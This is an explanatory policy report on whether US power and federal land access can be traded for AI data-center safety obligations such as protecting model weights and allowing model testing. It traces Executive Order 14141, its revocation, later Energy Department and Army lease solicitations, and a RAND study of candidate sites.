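# Making AI data centers accept safety obligations in return for grid power and federal land

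## Why tie power or federal land to AI safety obligations?

AI data centers house the specialised computers that train and run AI models, and the largest use as much electricity as a city. In the United States, government agencies and regulated utilities control much of the access to that electricity, and federal agencies also own land where developers could build. Some officials and researchers want to use this control to bargain with developers. A developer would get power, permits or a site sooner, and in return it would protect its models from theft, let the government test them, or report on what it does with them. President Biden put a version of this bargain into Executive Order 14141 in January 2025, and President Trump revoked the order that July.

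### Gigawatt-scale data centers and the shortage of power

A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear plant. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is one of the first campuses to need that much. According to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, the site takes 875 acres, about $32 billion in construction and computing equipment, a few thousand building workers and around two years of work. At full size it will draw about as much power as Seattle uses on average. Comparisons with homes depend on how one counts. Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, equates Abilene's planned 1.2 gigawatts with as many as 313,000 median family homes at peak load. Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*, equates a single gigawatt with 750,000 homes, or 1.3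 kilowatts each, which looks like an average over the year.

Most of the electricity goes to the chips. A standard Nvidia cabinet holds 72 of them and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a cabinet in an ordinary data center. Distance from users hardly matters, because Epoch AI calculates that a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model takes about ten seconds to write a thousand-word answer. Developers therefore build where they can get power.

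Companies are building AI data centers quickly. Quartz (2026) reported in May that Epoch AI expected five sites of a gigawatt or more to come online in 2026. The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Data centers of all kinds now use roughly 4.5 percent of US electricity (Marshall, *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*, 2026). Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) estimates that their share will reach 11.8 percent in 2030, with a range of 9.5 to 15.3 percent.

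The grid moves more slowly. Osmonbekov reports that developers typically ask for power within two years. But the US power plants that opened in 2025 took a median of five years to get from a connection request to commercial operation, and a new transmission line takes ten years on average. Gillett argues that America has enough electricity in total but cannot get it to the right places. This fits the assessment by the economists Makholm and Olive (2026), in *“Large Loads”—Meaning Data Centers—Won’t Wait*, that electricity is the main constraint among the electricity, land and water a data center needs.

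Some of the apparent demand for grid power isn't real. Developers have requested 1,066 gigawatts of grid connections, according to a Wood Mackenzie figure cited in TechRadar's *How do you know what's real?* (2026), but the consultancy expects utilities to commit to only about 28 percent of that. Many developers file the same project with several utilities, and speculators file projects that have no customer. Even so, PJM, the grid operator for much of the Midwest and East Coast, missed its target for reserve generation by 6.8 gigawatts in its summer 2026 auction. A developer with chips on order and no power has good reason to pay for an earlier place in the queue, and a safety condition would rely on that willingness.

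### The approvals a project needs

On private land, a developer first buys or leases the plot and gets permission to build from the city, county or state, whose officials may know very little about the project. *Why Texas Is Making Data Centers Wait* (McEntush, 2026), written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, describes county commissioners in Texas who had to consider a tax waiver for "Project Patriot" without knowing which company was behind it.

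The new customer next deals with the utility, the company that delivers the electricity. The utility studies which lines and substations the customer would need and charges for the study. Increasingly, it also asks for collateral and a long contract so that other customers do not pay for unused equipment. Exelon, which owns utilities in the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest, began to require binding financial commitments, and this reduced the data-center demand it rated as highly probable from 18 gigawatts to about 11.

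A state utility commission regulates the rates and terms of that retail service and sometimes rules on a particular project. In May 2026, the Texas commission approved a 760-megawatt campus beside a gas plant on condition that the campus can cut its grid use, or switch to backup power, within 30 minutes of a call from the state's grid operator.

In much of the country, a regional grid operator such as PJM must also confirm that the transmission system can carry the load, which is one of the slow steps. In November 2026, PJM asked for permission to study large customers and new power plants together in a 12-month process that would cover any customer of 50 megawatts or more at one location, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026).

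The permission has to come from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales. FERC approves each grid operator's tariff, the document that sets the rates and terms of service, and does not normally license individual data centers. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) explains that in June 2026 FERC ordered six grid operators to justify or change their rules for large loads, but left retail service, siting and retail rates to the states. One of the grid operators, PJM, planned to cut off large customers first in a shortage if they had not brought matching new generation. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that FERC turned most of the plan down in October because it intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory.

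On-site generators bring in another authority, usually a state or local air agency that issues permits under the federal Clean Air Act. Facilities that emit more than 100 tons of pollutants a year face major permitting requirements, and Epoch AI estimates that gigawatt-scale diesel generators could reach that limit within hours. These permits matter more as developers become less willing to wait for grid power. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports, based on satellite data, that about a fifth of US projects for on-site gas power have started clearing land or building.

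On a federal site, this chain starts differently because the land agency becomes the landlord. When Biden signed his order, the White House said the Defense and Energy departments would choose suitable sites, invite competing proposals and lease the land to companies that would build at their own expense. Because a lease is a federal decision, the National Environmental Policy Act requires the agency to examine the environmental effects before granting one. The quickest route is a "categorical exclusion", which covers types of project that do not significantly affect the environment.

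But the lease does not include electricity, so the tenant still needs a utility and usually a grid operator, or its own power plant. In *AI Data Center Siting on Federal Lands* (2026), RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, found that nearly every candidate site it assessed from the two departments lacked the generating capacity for a gigawatt-scale data center. Leverage over a project is therefore split. The Defense and Energy departments control the land, and they have national-security staff and a reason to care about stolen models. The bodies that control power mostly have a mandate for reliability and fair rates.

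### Conditions and general rules

A condition is an obligation that a developer accepts in order to get something, whereas a general rule binds every developer, including those that want nothing from the government. If a statute required anyone who trains a very capable model to protect it to a certain standard, a developer could not escape the duty by moving to another American site. If the same standard appeared only in the lease of a federal site, the developer could decline the lease and build on private land.

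Despite that weakness, a government might choose conditions mainly because it may have no AI statute to enforce. A general rule requires either a new law or an agency that the legislature has already empowered to make the rule. An agency with authority to lease land can negotiate lease terms under existing law, within the limits that law sets. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, built its 2025 proposal for "Special Compute Zones" on this basis. In these zones, the government would speed up permits and help finance power plants for clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, and developers would commit to stronger security. The proposal's main list contained only actions for the executive branch.

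IFP also had an economic reason. An AI company that spends enough to keep out the best state-backed hackers risks falling behind rivals that do not. A general rule would address this by making every company bear the cost, whereas a condition compensates the company that pays for security by getting it power sooner, and requires nothing of its rivals. The argument is plausible, but it depends on earlier power being worth more than the security costs, and on the government being able to provide it.

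Conditions are also easier to undo. Biden's order lasted about six months. A statute would have needed another vote in Congress.

### Five kinds of obligation

Governments and utilities attach many conditions to power and land, and "safety" can describe several of them. It helps to sort the conditions by what they protect.

| Obligation | What the developer undertakes | The harm it addresses |
|---|---|---|
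| Protecting model weights | To guard the learned numbers that make up a model, through building design, network isolation and staff vetting | Theft by criminals or foreign states |
| Testing models | To let a government body or outside evaluator examine a model for dangerous abilities | Use of a model whose risks nobody has measured |
| Reporting | To tell an agency about training runs, security breaches or accidents | Officials who learn of a danger too late |
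| Keeping the grid stable | To cut demand or switch to backup power when supply is short | Blackouts |
| Protecting other customers from cost | To pay for new lines and power plants, and to post collateral | Higher bills for households and businesses |

Most of the conditions now in force concern grid stability and cost, not AI safety. They would make just as much sense for an aluminium smelter, and they don't affect what a model can do or who might steal it. FERC's June orders, for example, dealt with application procedures, the cost of grid upgrades, customers located beside power plants, flexible service and coordinated studies. According to the law firm Willkie's *FERC directs grid operators to reform procedures for large loads* (2026), the orders aimed to connect large customers while maintaining reliability and protecting ratepayers. The grid operators responded with faster studies,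 flexible demand, rules for customers that bring their own generating capacity and more open accounting of costs, according to Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026).

In October 2026, PJM started a registry in which utilities must list customers that use large amounts of electricity at a single site, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. The registry helps PJM plan for demand, but it does not show which models a customer trains. Texas has had trouble getting even simpler information. By June 2026, only 28 of 377 companies had answered a state survey about their resource use, McEntush notes.

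Biden's order came closest to trading land for AI safety, since its lease terms included laboratory security and an evaluation of the national-security implications of models developed on the site. But most of its obligations served other purposes. The White House also listed full payment of costs, new clean power, prevailing wages and purchases of American-made chips.

Of the AI safety obligations, weight protection has the most developed standard. The reason to single out weights is that they are expensive to produce and cheap to use once stolen. RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, against an estimated cost of less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens (about 750 words) with a finished model. RAND's scale has five security levels, each named for the attackers a system could probably stop:

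- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional hackers who take opportunities as they find them.
- SL3: organised cybercrime groups and insiders.
- SL4: routine operations by leading state cyber agencies.
- SL5: the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

The security levels are far apart. For SL5, the preliminary draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attack comparable to a thousand experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. No public audit shows which level AI companies have reached. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4.

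Thiergart and colleagues also give a practical reason to bring up security while a developer is still looking for a site. SL5 needs shielded rooms, controlled entrances and special hardware, which a company must plan years ahead because it cannot add them at short notice. A lease or power contract comes early enough to influence the design, but a law passed after the building is finished may not.

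Even with good timing, the leverage depends on three conditions. First, a developer must want the power or land enough to accept the obligations rather than build elsewhere. Second, the agency or utility making the offer needs legal authority to require model security or testing, and most of the bodies in the approval chain were given their powers for other purposes. Third, someone must be able to detect violations and threaten a penalty more credible than shutting down a $30 billion campus.

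## What did the January 2025 executive order require?

Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office. Section 4 contains most of the bargain with developers. It directed the Defense and Energy departments to find sites for "frontier AI data centers", hold a competition for them and write certain obligations into the leases. The order defines a frontier AI data center as one able to train a model that roughly matches or exceeds the state of the art.

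### The timetable

| Deadline or target | Step |
|---|---|
| 28 February 2025 | The two departments each identify at least three possible sites, "if possible" |
| 31 March 2025 | They invite proposals, and developers have up to 30 days to respond |
| 30 June 2025 | They announce any winners and set out how the winners can apply for leases |
| End of 2025 | Agencies aim to issue all permits needed for construction |
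| 1 January 2026 | Tenants aim to start building |
| 14 January 2026 | The Defense Department issues rules on hardware security |
| 31 December 2027 | Tenants aim to run the data centers at full capacity |

All of these dates fell after Trump's inauguration. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *New Executive Order Outlines Program to Lease Federal Sites* (2025), called the schedule ambitious because projects of this type often take years to get permits and begin construction. The two years allowed for building were realistic, since Epoch AI gives about the same figure for OpenAI's campus in Abilene. The first year's schedule was harder to meet, because the departments had to find land, choose tenants and finish the permits. Under section 4(d), each secretary also had to determine whether the department had the legal authority to lease a given site for a frontier data center, and only sites that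 passed this check could enter the competition.

Winners gained only the opportunity to apply for a lease and the federal permits. They would pay for almost everything, including the land at fair market value, the agencies' environmental reviews, new transmission lines and the eventual decommissioning of the site. In return, they could expect the government to move quickly. Permitting agencies would put these projects first, and the Defense Department would carry out a general review of the environmental effects of AI data centers that each site's review could build on. The Energy Department would look for underused grid connections and work out with transmission companies which upgrades would bring power to the sites by the end of 2027, but the order did not guarantee any tenant electricity.

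### What applicants had to disclose, and how the departments would choose

Section 4(e) required an applicant to describe the frontier AI training it planned to do at the site. The applicant also had to propose security measures, including rules on which people and materials could enter, and submit construction schedules, financing methods and labor plans. The training plan would have shown officials early what kind of models a company meant to build, but the order did not require the company to update the plan once it had the site.

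Section 4(g) listed 16 factors for choosing winners. One was the applicant's safety and security measures and its ability to carry them out. Others included its finances, the skill of its AI staff, its labor standards, its experience with similar construction and its plans to commercialise what it developed, including model weights. The order did not specify how much each factor counted or set a minimum for any of them, so a well-funded applicant with mediocre security could have won. The departments also had to pick at least one joint proposal from small or medium-sized organisations, if a qualified one applied. Such a group might have struggled to pay for protection against state hackers.

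### The safety terms

Section 4(h) set out the obligations that would continue after the competition. It listed ten lease terms, four of which dealt with the security or the risks of AI.

Term (iv) would have required tenants to follow technical standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security, and the property to be protected included model weights "developed, acquired, modified, used, or stored at the site". The order left the choice of standards to the Commerce Department, acting through its standards agency, NIST, and NIST's AI Safety Institute (AISI), which has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They were to choose from existing standards while AISI wrote new guidelines for training and running frontier AI. The order set no target comparable to RAND's SL4 or SL5, so the security requirements in a lease could have been strict or ordinary.

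Term (v) required whoever owned or operated the data center to sign a memorandum of understanding with AISI on joint research and model evaluations, to assess "the national-security or other significant risks" of the models. The term also covered models that a company only ran or stored at the site, so a developer could not avoid it by training a model elsewhere and moving it in afterwards. But the order allowed one company to own a data center and others to work in it. Because the memorandum bound only owners and operators, an AI company that rented computers there might not have had to sign.

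The reporting duty, in term (vi), required tenants to tell the government who was investing in the data center and in the models running there. They also had to limit the involvement of anyone the Defense or Energy secretary objected to on national-security grounds. This would have helped to keep hostile investors out. None of the ten terms expressly required tenants to report a large training run or a stolen model, although the security standards under term (iv) might have covered breaches.

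Term (vii) combined safety with procurement. Tenants would work with the government on "regularly recurring assessments" of the national-security implications of models developed on federal sites. They would also offer the government access to those models for national-security work, on terms no worse than market rates. The right to buy access makes a model useful to the military but not safer. When he signed the order, Biden (2025) said in *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership* that the evaluations would look for both risks and ways a model could advance national-security goals.

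Section 4(i) gave the Defense Department a year to issue regulations with "heightened safeguards" for computing equipment on its sites. The regulations had to apply the high-impact standards of FedRAMP, the government's scheme for approving cloud services, and had to include penalties, which appear nowhere else in section 4. The Energy Department would impose equivalent rules as far as the law allowed. The deadline came two weeks after tenants were meant to start building, which was too late to influence the design of the building but might not have mattered for servers, since they arrive late in construction.

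### Gaps in the drafting

The two secretaries had to require these terms only as far as their legal powers allowed, and only where doing so was compatible with national defense, national security or the public interest. The first limit is routine, because a president cannot use an executive order to give a department powers that Congress has not granted. The second left room for judgment, so a secretary who believed that evaluations would slow American companies down in a race with China could have left out the memorandum on national-security grounds. The rules on disclosure and selection had similar qualifications, starting with "to the extent consistent with applicable law". Under Section 11, the order created no rights that anyone could enforce against the government, so an outsider could not have used it to sue over a missing term.

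The order did not require a model to pass a test before its developer released it. It set no threshold for unacceptable risk and no waiting period before release, and it did not oblige the developer to fix problems that evaluators found. If AISI had found that a model trained on a federal site could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the developer would have met its obligation by cooperating with the examination.

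Some of the drafting looks hurried. Section 4(i) cites 4(g)(iv) for the security requirements, but that paragraph only sets out a selection factor, and the requirements are in 4(h)(iv). The clause on costs similarly cites 4(g)(ii), on AI training, instead of 4(h)(ii), which contains the clean-power requirement. A court would probably have understood what the drafters meant, but a reluctant tenant could have used the errors to dispute its obligations.

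The order's largest gap was that its safety terms applied only to work at a handful of federal sites, while some of its benefits were available anywhere in the country. Section 9 directed permitting agencies to assign dedicated staff to AI infrastructure in general, and directed the Army Corps of Engineers to look for existing nationwide permits that data center builders could use. A developer on private land could have used this help without accepting any security obligation, so it had slightly less reason to want a federal site.

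### Clean power, labor and American chips

The other six lease terms had little to do with AI safety. They set the construction targets, required the tenant to pay all costs, and dealt with clean power, American-made chips and access for smaller firms.

The clean power requirement was the most demanding. By the time a data center was running, its tenant had to have bought enough new clean generation to meet the site's planned needs in every hour, and the power had to be deliverable to the site. Buying as much solar power in a year as the site consumed would not have been enough, because a solar farm produces nothing at night. A gas plant counted as clean only if it captured at least 90 percent of its carbon dioxide and stored it permanently. Tenants also had to explore geothermal power, long-duration storage and similar options.

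A developer had to buy an "appropriate share", by value, of advanced processors made in the United States, or get approval for a plan to qualify such chips for later use. The order left the departments to define "appropriate". Tenants also had to plan how to offer spare computing capacity to startups and small firms. This could have conflicted with the security terms, since each outside customer would also have access to the facility's systems.

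Biden's statement listed prevailing wages and good labor relations among the lease obligations, but they are not among the ten terms in 4(h). They appear in the application requirements and the selection factors, so a strong offer on labor would have improved a company's chances.

IFP, the think tank behind the Special Compute Zones proposal, thought the clean-power term made the offer unattractive. It argued that the term put companies building in the United States at a disadvantage, because gas turbines had to supply much of the power in the near term. In ChinaTalk's *Energy*, an interview with several people who worked on the policy, IFP's Tim Fist added that nobody could install carbon capture fast enough to make the gas exception useful.

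The order called for the data centers to be fully operational by the end of 2027, but much of the clean power they were meant to use was expected later. Ben Della Rocca, who led the work on the order at Biden's National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that conventional geothermal plants and solar farms with batteries could contribute by about 2028. He expected newer geothermal methods mostly after that, and nuclear power in the 2030s. A one-gigawatt campus running on geothermal power would also need about 300 wells, based on IFP's estimate that three wells produce about 10 megawatts.

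Dropping the clean-power term would not have solved the problem, though. According to IFP's own figures, an efficient gas plant takes at least three years to build, and GE Vernova, the largest turbine maker, had reportedly sold out beyond 2030. Developers were short of time, and the order required them to use the sources of power that would take longest to build. The price of clean power was probably not the obstacle, since IFP puts electricity at only about 5 percent of the cost of owning an AI data center. The labor and chip terms were light compared with the clean-power term. The burden of the security terms is harder to judge because nobody had yet chosen the standards.

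### Were the security terms and the permitting help enough?

IFP agreed with the idea of trading help for security, but wrote that the order's security requirements were "not yet sufficient" to stop adversaries from stealing strategically important AI technology. It wanted the government to name a set of existing federal standards and add direct help from intelligence agencies. Its criticism of the text is fair, since term (iv) didn't specify how strong the promised standards would be. But naming standards would have only partly solved the problem. FedRAMP's high level, which was on IFP's list, was already in section 4(i), and IFP conceded that the whole list would not fully protect a data center against the most sophisticated attackers. Much would have depended on the guidelines that AISI still had to write.

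IFP's other complaint was that developers got too little in return. It said the order had no comprehensive plan to make environmental reviews of federal sites faster and more predictable, and no remedy for the turbine shortage. IFP wanted the president to get equipment and shorten the reviews by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put defense-related orders ahead of others and finance production.

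Della Rocca defended the order mainly on grounds of speed. He argued that developers on federal sites avoid many of the state and local land-use permits that usually delay data centers, and that the agencies could work to shorten the federal reviews that replace them. He also pointed to little-used powers that let the Energy Department build transmission lines jointly with private companies. He thought these powers might in some cases avoid years of state proceedings for lines of a few dozen miles.

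He was also wary of legal shortcuts. If an agency stretches its national-security powers and opponents sue, a court can halt construction during the case, and the project may lose more time than it saved. IFP expected judges to defer to the government on national security, so the two sides disagreed more about how courts would treat an aggressive use of emergency powers than about the aim.

Della Rocca's argument is stronger for the data center than for the power lines that supply it. Gibson Dunn noted that the order did not address the owners of local distribution grids, which states generally regulate, and did nothing to speed up the many non-federal permits that new transmission facilities would probably need. RAND later found that almost every candidate site lacked generating capacity, which made this a serious limitation.

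### How far the order got

The law firm Winston & Strawn warned in *Biden's Executive Order on Advancing United States Leadership in AI Infrastructure* that the incoming administration might alter or repeal the order. Trump soon repealed nearly eighty of Biden's orders, including the 2023 order on safe and trustworthy AI, under which NIST had produced some of the guidance that the lease standards were supposed to reflect. He left the infrastructure order in place at first, and a commentary from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, urged him to consider it thoroughly before cutting it.

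Trump revoked the order in July 2025. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) justified the revocation by saying the order "would have saddled" data centers on federal land with "pages of DEI and climate requirements". The order did include climate requirements, but none of its ten lease terms concerned diversity. The fact sheet contained no objection to the security standards or the evaluations, but the revocation removed them too.

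By then the deadlines for naming sites, inviting proposals and announcing winners had all passed. It is unclear how much of the preparatory work the departments had finished, but there is no public sign that either had chosen a winner or signed a lease on these terms. As far as is known, no developer ever had to decide whether faster permits on federal land were worth the obligations attached.

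## What do federal sites require of AI developers now?

The Trump administration kept Biden's plan to put data centers on federal land but dropped the AI obligations. Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, signed on 23 July 2025, revokes Biden's order and does not require developers to protect model weights, submit models for testing or report on their AI work. Any obligations on a federal site now come from the agency that offers the land, and they mostly concern electricity, money and foreign ownership.

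### Executive Order 14318

Biden's order dealt with frontier AI data centers, while the new one sorts projects by how much electricity they need. It defines a data center project as a facility that requires more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI training, inference (running a finished model), simulation or generating synthetic data. This threshold is about a twelfth of the power OpenAI plans to use in Abilene. A company that only rents out computers to run other firms' models could therefore benefit.

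The order helps "qualifying projects". A project qualifies if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, it adds more than 100 megawatts of load, it protects national security, or one of four cabinet secretaries designates it. Every data center project qualifies automatically, because a facility must exceed 100 megawatts to count as one. The order also covers the factories, power plants and transmission lines that supply data centers, and the other three criteria matter mainly to them.

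The order requires the Commerce Department to set up financial support, which could include loans, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy a project's output. Agencies must look for existing categorical exclusions from environmental review and help create new ones. The order presumes that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not trigger a review. The Environmental Protection Agency must speed up permits by changing its air, water and waste rules, and must find polluted industrial land that developers could reuse.

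Much of this help is also available on private land. The order lets the federal permitting council use FAST-41, a program that coordinates the timetables of the agencies reviewing a project and publishes the project's progress. In April 2026, QTS's Richmond Technology Park became the first data center project in the program, according to Data Center Frontier's *Build Fast, Pay Your Way* (2026).

Section 9 of the order directs the Interior and Energy departments to offer federal sites, and the Defense Department to lease land on bases competitively when it sees a need. Interior and Energy must consult the Commerce Department about which companies should get the sites. Commerce also houses CAISI, the government's AI testing center. Officials could therefore use the consultation to ask about a company's model security, but the order does not direct them to. Military leases are "subject to security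 and force protection considerations", which concern the protection of the base and its personnel.

### From 16 Energy Department sites to four

The Energy Department had started looking for sites before the revocation. In April 2025 it asked companies for information about building on 16 possible sites, aiming to have data centers running by the end of 2027. On 24 July, the day after Trump signed his order, Energy Secretary Chris Wright picked four of them. All four have a history of nuclear work, and Perkins Coie's *Department Of Energy Solicits Proposals For AI Data Centers And Co-located Power* (2025) describes what each offers.

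| Site | Land on offer | Proposals due | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho National Laboratory | About 44,000 acres identified for rapid projects | 7 November 2025 | Choice expected by 19 December 2025; outcome unclear |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | About 245 acres | 1 December 2025 | Outcome unclear |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | 250 to 450 acres, out of more than 3,100 | 9 January 2026 | Amentum chosen to negotiate in July 2026 |
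| Paducah, Kentucky | About 785 acres | 30 January 2026 | Outcome unclear |

The Savannah River deadline was originally in early December 2025. SamSearch's *Request for Proposals* (2025), a copy of the later notice, gives the January date.

A tenant gets little more than the land. Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects* reports that, at an information day for the Idaho site, officials told developers the department would not supply water rights, a fiber connection or electricity from its own network. Developers would have to buy water rights on the open market. The officials did promise to use categorical exclusions liberally.

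The Department of Energy expects 6 to 18 months of preparation, one or two years of construction and at least ten years of operation, according to *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025). The developer pays for all three stages and owes rent, mainly in cash. It can apply separately for a federal energy loan, which may cover up to 80 percent of eligible costs. But renting the land below the market rate may make the loan harder to get, because the law restricts combining the two kinds of support.

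### The terms at Oak Ridge

The Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), which covers Oak Ridge, requires applicants to submit a security plan for "potential cyber, physical, supply chain, and other security risks". The department expects to refine the plan with the winner, based on existing standards and the site's needs. It will then review security for the life of the lease. It can demand changes if it finds a new risk, and it can end the lease if the developer cannot reduce a serious risk far enough.

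The requirements and selection criteria include nothing about model weights or model testing. A plan for cyber risks could cover the theft of weights, and the department could ask for that in the negotiations. But the request does not set a security level or specify which standards apply. Model testing would be harder to fit into the plan, because a model's dangerous abilities have little to do with the building's security.

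The request is more specific about the site's history. Part of the land is the footprint of K-25, a mile-long uranium plant from the Manhattan Project. A developer would probably have to design any data center there so that visitors on a nearby viewing platform can see how large the plant was.

Security also has a modest role in choosing the winner. Of the five selection factors, the applicant's finances and the rent or other return to the government count most. The security plan is one of 17 topics in the project plan, which is one of the two least important factors. A middle-ranked factor covers experience and whether the applicant understands and accepts the site's security requirements. As under Biden's order, a rich applicant with a mediocre plan could still win, although the department can exclude a proposal it considers too risky.

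The rules on foreign ownership are much stricter. Only organisations formed under US law, with majority domestic ownership and control, can apply. They must certify that no participant is an "entity of concern", a category that includes firms on the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. They must also disclose each participant's foreign connections and, throughout the lease, report changes within 15 business days. The department can require a person or company to leave the project, and its decision on a foreign-influence review is final.

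These rules make it harder for a hostile government to gain control of the building or place someone inside the project. They offer less protection against hackers who steal model weights over a network. They also may not cover every AI company at the site, since a customer that only rents computers might not count as a participant. The developer needs written approval for any sublease, which gives the department some control over who moves in, but an ordinary cloud-computing contract might not count as a sublease.

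The reporting section is one sentence long and leaves the details to the final lease. Applicants should explain who will use the data center and how, so officials might learn which AI company is the customer. Applicants do not have to describe planned frontier training, although Biden's order would have required them to.

Federal data collection outside the leases also focuses on energy. In March 2026 the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, began voluntary surveys of data centers in three areas. The surveys cover power sources, electricity use, servers and cooling, according to Data Center Frontier.

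The Department of Energy wants each Oak Ridge proposal to include new power generation or a partnership with a new power project in the region. It especially welcomes nuclear and geothermal power, but a developer can start with grid power and add generation later. Applicants must plan for backup power, and the department encourages them to cut demand when the grid is short of power. They must also address possible harms to the area. FedScoop's *Energy seeks proposals for AI data centers at Oak Ridge* reports that these include higher bills for nearby customers, a less stable grid and water pollution. Misuse or theft of an AI model is not among the harms it reports.

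The law firms' summaries of the other Energy Department solicitations describe similar terms on energy and financing, and none lists an obligation to protect model weights or test models. The summaries may have omitted such terms, and a final lease could add them, but a developer reading the solicitations would have little reason to expect them.

### Savannah River and the choice of Amentum

Savannah River is the site where a deal has visibly moved forward. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, runs the competition there. On 20 July 2026 it chose Amentum, an engineering and government services contractor, to negotiate a lease in phases. According to NNSA (2026), the project would combine a 1-gigawatt data center with about 2 gigawatts of on-site generation, from natural gas at first and nuclear power later.

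Amentum does not have a lease yet. The two sides still have to agree on terms, and the project needs permits, federal approvals, and safety and security evaluations. NNSA did not say what the evaluations would cover, and its announcement named no AI company that would use the data center. Amentum does not develop frontier models, so if its lease contained a duty to protect weights or allow testing, it would have to pass that duty on to its customers, who would control the models.

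The department is also involved in a much larger project in Pike County, Ohio, outside the four-site competition. SB Energy and SoftBank plan 10 gigawatts of data centers there, with 10 gigawatts of new generation, mostly from gas. SB Energy has agreed to pay for $4.2 billion of transmission work so that other customers don't have to. As Data Center Frontier describes it, the commitment covers electricity costs and doesn't address the AI models.

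### Military bases

The military leases land to private developers under 10 U.S.C. 2667, usually through what it calls an enhanced use lease. In 2025 the Army and Air Force invited data center proposals for several bases, with mixed results. Developers could find comparable private land and were wary of the leasing restrictions, environmental reviews and base security rules, according to the National Law Review (2026). Their hesitation is some of the best available evidence of what federal land is worth to them. At the time, the government was not known to be asking for any AI safety commitments.

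The Army has since made awards for power projects at six bases. The National Law Review does not name the bases, so reports of data center deals at Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah cannot be confirmed from it.

On 19 November 2026 the Army asked for proposals at nine more bases, with a deadline of 18 January 2027. The bases range from Fort Bragg in North Carolina to Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington state, and TechRadar's *The US Army is handing out land for new AI data centers* lists them. Companies can now propose a power plant, with or without a data center, but not a data center alone.

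If a proposal includes a data center, the Army would most like one that can handle classified work, followed by a very large facility for AI and other heavy computing. The preference for classified work comes closer to protecting model weights than anything in the Oak Ridge request, because classified work brings strict rules on buildings, staff and networks that would make a model stored there harder to steal. But this is only a preference, and the rules would exist to protect government secrets. A developer could offer a classified wing and run its commercial models in an ordinary building next door.

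The Army has firmer requirements for backup power. The developer must start supplying the base with electricity within an hour of a grid failure and be able to continue for at least 14 days. The Army favors proposals that would supply power for longer, up to 90 days. The developer must also build any equipment the base needs to receive the power.

In return, the Army gives the developer an initial 25-year lease. The developer must pay at least market rent, preferably in services or improvements to the base. It must also find its own customers, because the Army does not promise to buy electricity or computing. Only US organisations that are majority domestically owned and controlled can apply, and the Army restricts foreign participation and the sourcing of equipment and batteries. The National Law Review warns that developers must also plan for physical security and cybersecurity requirements,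 but it lists no terms on model weights or testing.

The Army may get a better response than in 2025 because local opposition has made private sites harder to develop. On some bases, state and local governments have limited authority over what a tenant builds. The Army still requires applicants to assess likely opposition and explain how they would respond.

### Compared with Biden's order

| Subject | Executive Order 14141, revoked | Oak Ridge request, 2025 | Army request, November 2026 |
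|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Security standards that expressly covered weights | General security plan; weights not mentioned | Preference for buildings suited to classified work; no weight-protection term reported |
| Model testing | Agreement with AISI and recurring assessments | None | None reported |
| Foreign involvement | Disclosure of investors in the data center and its models | Majority US ownership; disclosure of foreign connections | Majority US ownership; limits on foreign participation and equipment |
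| AI training | Description of planned frontier training | No description required | None reported |
| Electricity | Enough new clean power for every hour | New generation; nuclear and geothermal welcome, gas allowed | New generation; at least 14 days of backup for the base |

The ownership rules are now stricter in one way, since Biden's order would have let the departments consider a majority foreign-owned company. But his order also covered investors in the models running at the site, while the Oak Ridge disclosures cover only project participants. The energy terms are easier to meet because a developer can rely on gas without capturing the carbon.

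### RAND's study of 31 sites

For many developers, electricity is likely to be the main problem with a federal site. RAND compared 12 military sites with 17 Energy Department sites, and its cost model covered 31 locations in all, including some from private industry. RAND estimated the cost of powering a 1-gigawatt data center at each location in present value, which converts spending over many years into a single sum today. It did this for four ways of generating the power, then varied the data center's size, borrowing costs and cooling needs to see whether the ranking changed.

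No site was best under all conditions. Sites in the Southwest did well in most scenarios, while several in the Northeast were consistently near the bottom. Nearly all the government sites lack enough generating capacity, so developers would need new energy infrastructure, which at gigawatt scale costs about as much as the data center. This weakens the government's bargaining position, since land saves developers little if they still have to pay for a power plant. Amentum's plan for Savannah River shows how large the extra work can be.

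RAND also held a workshop in which 14 people from government and industry worked through a crisis at an imaginary federal site. In the scenario, local opposition, lawsuits and disputes over infrastructure grew into a national-security problem. The exercise shows that a federal lease would not necessarily protect a project from local opposition, though it can't show how likely such a crisis is.

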